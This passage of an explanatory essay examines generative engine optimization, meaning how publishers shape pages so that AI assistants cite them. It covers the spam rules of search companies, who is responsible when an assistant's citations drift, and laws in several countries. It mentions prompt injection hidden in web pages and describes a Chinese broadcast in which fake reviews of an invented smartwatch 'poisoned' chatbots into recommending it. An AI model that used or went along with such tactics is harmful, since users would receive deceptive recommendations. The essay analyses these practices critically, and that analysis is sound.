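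A developer can disclose some of its information and withhold the rest. It could announce that it rewards first-hand tests with published recordings, which are hard to fake, and keep secret how it detects copied tables. In the example above, announcing the reward for videos does no harm as long as the reward is 5. This only works if the developer has done the audit and knows which features are hard to fake.

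### Spam rules and what companies now say

Google has the most detailed public rules on content written to influence AI answers. Under its spam policies, spam includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Google added this clarification on 15 May 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the clarification applied existing rules to AI answers and created no new ones. The policies prohibit hidden text, copying other sites without adding value, and generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a machine writes them. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

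Microsoft rewrote its guidelines for Bing in February 2026 to cover its Copilot assistant as well as ordinary search. According to Search Engine Journal, the section on keyword stuffing now also covers "artificially engineered language" designed to trigger citations. Another section deals with prompt injection, which means putting instructions for a language model in a web page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* reports that spammy sites risk being demoted in Bing's results or removed from them.

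The same guidelines call GEO legitimate and give advice on it. They recommend stating facts directly, putting essential information near the top and keeping each page to a single topic, because such pages are more likely to serve as sources. In June 2026, Microsoft also promised site owners that its analytics tool, Clarity, would give them recommendations to help them "appear more often in AI answers". A developer that publishes a preference and then helps publishers satisfy it deliberately adds to the optimization pressure. This may be harmless where the advice also helps readers, as stating facts directly does.

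Google instead tells site owners that there is no ideal page length and that they don't need to break text into pieces for AI. If Ines follows Microsoft's advice and splits her reviews into separate pages on noise, price and size, Google may treat them as harmless organization or as the start of a mass-produced set of pages, depending on how many she makes and why.

OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* FAQ states that any public website can appear in ChatGPT search and advises site owners not to block the company's search crawler. Anthropic also explains how site owners can allow or block its crawlers. When almost any site can appear, users depend on the ranking and the model to keep manipulative pages out of the answers.

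A penalty deters people only if they are likely enough to be caught. If a company can earn $10,000 from fake reviews and would lose $50,000 if Google caught it, breaking the rule is profitable on average when the chance of being caught is below 20%. A spammer who would lose only a $500 site would go ahead even if detection were certain, as long as the money came in first. Penalties therefore work best against established businesses, which have more to lose.

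Some evidence suggests that enforcement can work against popular GEO tactics. In January 2026, many software companies that had published lists with themselves at the top lost much of the ranking they had gained on Google, according to an analysis by Lily Ray described in Search Engine Roundtable. Google didn't confirm that it had targeted such lists, so the drop may have had another cause.

The law can also limit penalties. After talks with the European Commission, Google changed its penalties in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) for pages that borrow a site's reputation. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that since 30 August, for people searching in the area, Google may treat the offending pages as separate from the rest of the site instead of demoting them. A casino advertisement on a medical site would then compete with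 other casino pages on its own merits. Outside the area, Google can still demote such pages.

Google complained that too broad a reading of the EU's Digital Markets Act could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. The European approach has the advantage of removing the benefit a page gets from its host site's reputation without penalizing a page that might be useful. But it deters less, because a company that rents space on a respected site risks little more than the rent, and Google says a section treated separately from the main site doesn't immediately lose that site's ranking signals.

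All these rules depend on telling manipulation from ordinary editing, but the edited page may look the same in both cases. Ines might move her verdict to the top because readers asked for it or because it makes an assistant more likely to choose her page. Nachimovsky and colleagues suggest that future research look for mechanisms that discourage edits made for rank without penalizing other updates. Google's rule against mass-produced pages depends on their main purpose, which a reviewer can only infer, so stricter enforcement would catch more spam but also penalize more honest publishers.

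### Paying and crediting original work

If 20 pages repeat Ines's noise measurement, an assistant can cite any of them for it. Copying is then the cheapest way to compete, because a copier doesn't have to buy a kettle to test. An assistant that traced the figure to Ines and cited her would reward measuring instead, and the copies would earn nothing from her work.

Google encourages original work in its guide for site owners. It contrasts a commonplace article, "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers", with an account of why somebody waived a house inspection and what the sewer line looked like. Google expects such unique content to influence a site's presence in AI answers more than anything else in the guide. This prediction comes from the company that runs the ranking, and the guide contains no data to support it.

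Licence payments are another way to fund original work, but they don't seem to affect which sites an assistant finds. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* that OpenAI's own search index treated sites with and without a licensing deal alike. This is good for Ines, who will never have a deal. It also means that paying a newspaper for its archive doesn't in itself change what other publishers must do to be cited.

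It is hard to tell where a fact was first published. A large site may copy Ines's figure within the hour, a crawler may visit the large site first, and dates on pages are easy to change. Matching figures also don't prove copying. If two people each measure the noise of the same kettle and get 62 decibels, the second deserves credit for confirming the result.

A reward for new facts also encourages people to make them up. If a reviewer invents a figure, nobody else will have it, so it looks like the reviewer's own discovery to a system that looks for originality. Somebody therefore has to check a few of the claims. An AI company could buy a sample of kettles, measure them and stop citing sites whose figures were badly wrong. That would be cheap for kettles, but checking claims about medical treatments or wars can take years or be impossible.

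## Who is responsible for what the loop does?

Suppose an assistant slightly favours pages that compare several products. The preference came from training, and nobody at the company that built the assistant chose it. Consultants notice and add "publish a comparison page" to their checklists. A hundred honest kettle shops follow the advice. Each new page is accurate and carries the shop's name, but nobody needed it, because the same figures were already on the shop's product pages.

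Until then, the only pages that matched the usual kettle questions were 50 useful guides, including one by Ines. The assistant reads ten pages for each answer, so all ten were guides. Now 150 pages match, and even if the assistant picked among them at random, an average answer would draw on only 3.3 guides. Yet if any one shop deleted its page, the assistant would read only about one more guide in every 45 answers. No single shop did noticeable harm, but together the shops took two-thirds of the guides' places, and some guide writers may give up.

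### Four tests of responsibility

People who assign responsibility usually ask who caused the harm, who could have foreseen it, who could have prevented it and who gained from it.

| Party | Cause | Foresight | Prevention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant developer | Gave the shops a reason to act | Yes, if it tests the assistant before release | Yes, for all the shops at once | Indirect, and worse answers could cost it users |
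| One shop | 0.02 guides per answer | Knew its own page was unneeded, but hardly knew of the other 99 | Only its own page | A few sales at most |
| Consultant who advised 40 shops | 1.2 guides per answer | Better than any client | Yes, by changing the advice | Fees, even if the pages don't work |
| Search index provider | Supplied the pages | Could see similar pages multiply, but not how the assistant used them | Partly, by filtering them | Perhaps payment for searches |
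| Regulator | Only by failing to act | Not without the companies' data | Slowly, through rules | None |
| One user | Practically none | No | Hardly | A quick answer |

People usually test for a cause by asking what would have happened without it. Removing any one shop's page would restore only 0.022 guides per answer, so the 100 shops, tested one at a time, account for 2.2 of the 6.7 guides lost per answer. The other two-thirds of the loss can't be attributed to any single shop, because one page makes little difference once the other 99 exist. The consultant is easier to single out, because without those forty pages an average answer would draw on 4.5 guides instead of 3.3.

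Developers can't plausibly claim to be surprised that publishers adapt. In 2021, Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues warned that a biased ranking could accidentally change what people publish. The same year, Kozlowska, then a sociologist on Microsoft's Ethics & Society team, suggested in *Rethinking Gaming* that developers ask whether their product could create "a new cottage industry, like SEO consultancies". Foreseeing comparison pages in particular is harder, because a developer could do it only by testing the assistant's preferences.

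Gain is the weakest of the four tests, since a glazier gains from a storm without causing it. Gain matters more in deciding who should pay for repairs. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites estimates by the research firm iiMedia that China's GEO market grew by 67% in 2025 to 34.9 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion). Shops that adapt still have to pay the consultant, even though they may gain nothing once their rivals have done the same.

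Users meet almost none of the conditions for being responsible. They can open the ten pages an answer draws on, but they can't see the guides that are no longer among them. In *Situating Web Searching in Data Engineering*, a dissertation on how data engineers search, Griffin argues that people already take on, and are given, too much responsibility for how their searches turn out, while search engines have too much power.

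### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He argued that individual officials should answer for their own contributions to the result unless they acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected two common answers as general solutions: blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organization as a whole.

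Responsibility is harder to assign among the shops than in a government department. Officials attend the same meetings and leave records, while the shop owners have never met. The owner of the first shop also has a better excuse than the owner of the last, because the first couldn't have known that 99 others would follow, while the last could have found their pages with a quick search. Yet the first owner did about nine times as much harm, since the first page took 0.2 places per answer from the guides and the last took only 0.02.

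In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself. In his account, the people involved know this and expect enough others to act the same way. A shop owner who found the tip on a popular checklist might suspect that many competitors had read it too, but most owners probably never thought about it.

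### Holding the developer responsible

The developer sets the rule the assistant uses to select pages, and only the developer can see what the assistant reads across millions of answers. The developer could remove the preference for comparison pages with a single change, while persuading the shops would take a hundred separate conversations.

A developer could reply that it never intended the preference. That is a good defence against a charge of malice, but it is little excuse for carelessness. A brewery that accidentally pollutes a river is still at fault if it never tested its waste water. The defence also weakens over time, because a developer that has received complaints about vanishing guides can no longer claim it didn't know.

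The company could also say that the shops were writing for Google or for a rival's assistant. This may be true, and outsiders would find it hard to check. This defense suggests that responsibility should grow with an assistant's share of use, so a new company with few users would be less responsible than OpenAI or Google.

A more serious objection is that a duty to look after the web would give the developer power over it. If OpenAI had to keep useful kettle guides easy to find, OpenAI would decide which guides are useful. One answer is to narrow the duty so that the developer doesn't have to decide what the web should contain. The developer would test its assistant for preferences that reward nothing of value, remove those it can, and publish what it finds about the pages its assistant reads.

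### Holding publishers and consultants responsible

Each shop owner chose to publish the new page, knowing that it gave customers no information they couldn't already find on the site. If the pressure to get cited excused the owners, it would also excuse a shop that invents test results.

The owners could answer that restraint would lose them sales and give readers only 0.02 of a guide per answer. This defends publishing an unneeded page but not a false one, because an invented noise figure misleads every customer who relies on it, whatever the other shops do. Publishers are therefore fully responsible for whether their pages are true, but much less responsible for the combined effect of many true pages.

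SEO consultants spend much of their time on work that falls between good and bad optimization. For a 2019 study, the sociologist Malte Ziewitz did fieldwork with consultants in the United Kingdom to examine how they decide what is acceptable. He found that the line between good and bad kept shifting. Google's guidelines left consultants to resolve ambiguous cases themselves, and Ziewitz called their efforts to stay on the right side "ethical work". He concluded that talk of "gaming the system" is too simple because it sorts people into honest users and cheats.

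His starting case seems clear. In 2011, *The New York Times* reported that irrelevant pages across the web were linking to the American retailer J.C. Penney, and that these links had raised it in Google's results before the holiday season. Google then lowered the retailer's ranking. Kozlowska asks where the line would be in less obvious cases. Is it acceptable to trade links but not to pay for them? Does it matter whether a struggling small business or a large retailer does it?

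The kettle shops' consultants face the same kind of uncertainty, because one unneeded comparison page per shop breaks neither Google's rules nor Microsoft's. The study shows that search companies leave some of the moral decisions to others. It describes how consultants justify their choices but can't show that the choices are right, and people who earn their living close to breaking the rules may find the ambiguity convenient. A client who knows little about optimization also can't easily check a consultant's work, even though Google will penalize the client's site for any violation.

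### Perhaps nobody is at fault

The shops did nothing wrong by the standards that researchers have proposed. Martinez suggests four tests for telling fair optimization from manipulation:

1. The facts and qualifications on the page remain true.
2. Its statistics, reviews and references are genuine.
3. It informs readers and contains no hidden commands for the model.
4. It is open about its commercial purpose and treats competitors fairly.

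The comparison pages pass all four. Some customers may even like having the figures side by side. Every new page competes with older ones, and the people who wrote the guides never had a right to a fixed number of readers.

The result may still be harmful. Goren and colleagues chose to study edits that search engines consider legitimate, and pointed out that these can damage search as a whole. Martinez argues that nobody should recommend a tactic without qualification if it is useful when 10% of publishers adopt it but harmful when all of them do. By that standard, the consultants gave poor advice even though each client followed it honestly.

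People can also have a duty to repair something that wasn't their fault. A council clears a fallen tree from the road without first finding someone to blame. If nobody is at fault for the missing guides, it still matters who can bring them back, and the developer is in the best position to do so.

### Making it a shared duty

Some problems need a common rule because individual restraint achieves too little. Each shop might willingly give up its comparison page if the other 99 did the same, but none gains by going first. Griffin's *Extending searching* recounts that Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum made a broader case for public involvement in 2000, arguing that it would be a "bad idea" to let the market alone shape search engines.

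A regulator would struggle to write a rule against unneeded pages because it can't define them. Martinez recommends rules about truthfulness, disclosure and ways to appeal, because assistants change too fast for a list of approved formats to stay useful. However, the hundred shops already comply with such rules.

Another objection is that nobody carries out a duty that everyone shares. The reply is to divide the duty into tasks and give each to somebody in particular. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for a machine-learning conference, does this for three problems.

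The first is concentrated influence. When many people rely on one assistant, a small change in what it retrieves can redirect all their attention at once, and those who lose out can't find out why. Wen and colleagues gave seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 pairs of questions that differed only in wording. The Gemini models cited different websites for the two versions in every pair. Wen and colleagues want assistants to explain why they chose their sources and to offer users a second set of evidence. Critics say that citations already let people check an answer, but Wen and colleagues reply that citations show only the sources the assistant chose. Readers in the kettle case have the same problem, because they see ten reasonable pages and no sign of the missing guides.

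The second problem is undisclosed commercial influence. A company can place its message in reviews and forum posts, and the assistant then repeats it as neutral advice. Companies that hide their motives gain an advantage over those that buy labelled advertisements. Wen and colleagues propose that assistants label any source they rely on that has a commercial tie. One objection is that such labels would often be wrong and make readers distrust accurate pages. The researchers would therefore use only clear signals, such as tracking codes for sales commissions or sponsored-link tags. Labels based on these signals would usually miss pages such as a shop's comparison of its own kettles.

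The third problem is that most academic tests use a fixed set of pages, while GEO companies spread material across many sites and track the answers for months. Wen and colleagues suggest that outsiders question several assistants daily for two weeks and then weekly, which would cost roughly $50 to $300 if they use APIs. This audit could show whether guides were losing citations to shops, but not whether the people who write the guides had stopped.

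Filters that discard bad sources leave manipulators with less to gain, but Wen and colleagues argue that much commercial optimization consists of accurate text that breaks no policy. There are no grounds for filtering out the hundred comparison pages, so better filters don't make all this unnecessary.

### Laws against deceptive pages

The law is much clearer about deception than about gradual changes that nobody intended. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits businesses, including consultants, from writing or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, even if AI wrote the reviews. A business that buys such reviews breaks the rule if it knew or should have known that they were fake, so legal responsibility, like moral responsibility, depends partly on foresight.

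The same rule prohibits a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent. A software company that ranks its own product first could break this rule on a site that hides its owner, but probably not on a site under its own name. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, people who recommend a product should also disclose any payment or other connection that readers wouldn't expect.

An assistant can undo that disclosure by repeating the praise from a blogger's properly labeled sponsored kettle review without the label. Wen and colleagues propose that policymakers extend the FTC's approach to AI answers and make clear that hidden commercial influence in them can count as deceptive marketing. The existing rules were written with advertisers and reviewers in mind. The EU and the United Kingdom also prohibit fake reviews.

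China has paid the most public attention to GEO itself. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer rights show demonstrated how to promote a product that didn't exist. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider used GEO software that was openly on sale to invent a smartwatch called the Apollo-9, with reviews by fictional customers and experts. A popular chatbot soon recommended it, and several others did too within three days. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports just over ten fake articles and distinguishes this practice, known in China as "poisoning", from harmless GEO.

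Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reported two days later that regulators had joined experts in warning about the practice. China's unfair competition law already prohibits making false commercial claims and helping other businesses to make them with fake reviews, so it covers a GEO firm that sells reviews from invented customers. More rules may follow. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, by GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, reports that China's annual political meetings in early March gave priority to a comprehensive AI law and discussed GEO poisoning, though this doesn't yet create any legal obligations. The lawyers expect a crackdown like the one on online advertising after a similar broadcast a decade ago.

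None of these laws would apply to the hundred shops, whose pages are true and openly their own.

### Does any law cover drift?

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to assigning this responsibility. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including foreseeable ones, from how their services work. Google Search has been in this category since 2023. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot in the category (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

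The Commission's announcement lists risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, elections or fundamental rights, but not changes in what publishers write. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility, because the act lists media pluralism among the things at risk. Both work at AWO, an agency that advises on technology policy.

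Their argument is strong for newspapers. If ChatGPT stopped citing local papers and some of them closed, a country would have fewer independent sources of news. The argument is harder to extend to kettle guides. The act also mentions consumer protection, but to rely on that, a regulator would have to accept that slightly worse shopping advice amounts to a systemic risk. The Commission describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it often answers without searching the web. It can recommend a kettle that way too, and it isn't settled how far the duties cover such answers.

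The act may help researchers study drift more than it helps prevent it. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and others will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using approved-researcher access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

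The United Kingdom has written more specific rules, but only for Google. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator, decided that Google had a strategic position in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. The first set came into force on 3 December 2026. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its AI products, including the Gemini app, without lowering their rank in ordinary search. It must also take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately in its AI search features, and show publishers how people engage with their content there. From March 2027, publishers will be able to withhold individual pages.

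The second set comes into force on 17 December 2026 and covers ranking in ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must use objective criteria and ignore whether a publisher advertises with it or has withheld content from its AI. It must also give at least 30 business days' notice of important changes if publishers can act on them, and 15 if they can't. Advance notice saves honest publishers money, but anyone can use it to adapt to the changes. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) therefore lets Google withhold information that could help people manipulate its results.

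The CMA also had to decide who should look for harm to a market. It first proposed that when complaints suggested a ranking policy was damaging a market, Google should investigate and publish a report. Google objected that this was the regulator's job, and the CMA agreed. Now, if at least 50 publishers complain within 30 business days of an important change, Google must pass on their feedback and the CMA will judge the effect. This keeps Google from assessing itself, but the CMA sees less of the data than Google does.

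The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, objected to the original proposals because they did not address the causes of Google's market power. The CMA has since consulted on a further requirement about user choice, which was still a proposal in late October. None of the British rules applies to ChatGPT.

Even if the kettle shops' assistant were Google's AI Mode, the 50 guide writers would have trouble using the complaints process. The process covers the effects of a change to Google's ranking, and Google hadn't changed anything when the hundred shops added their pages.
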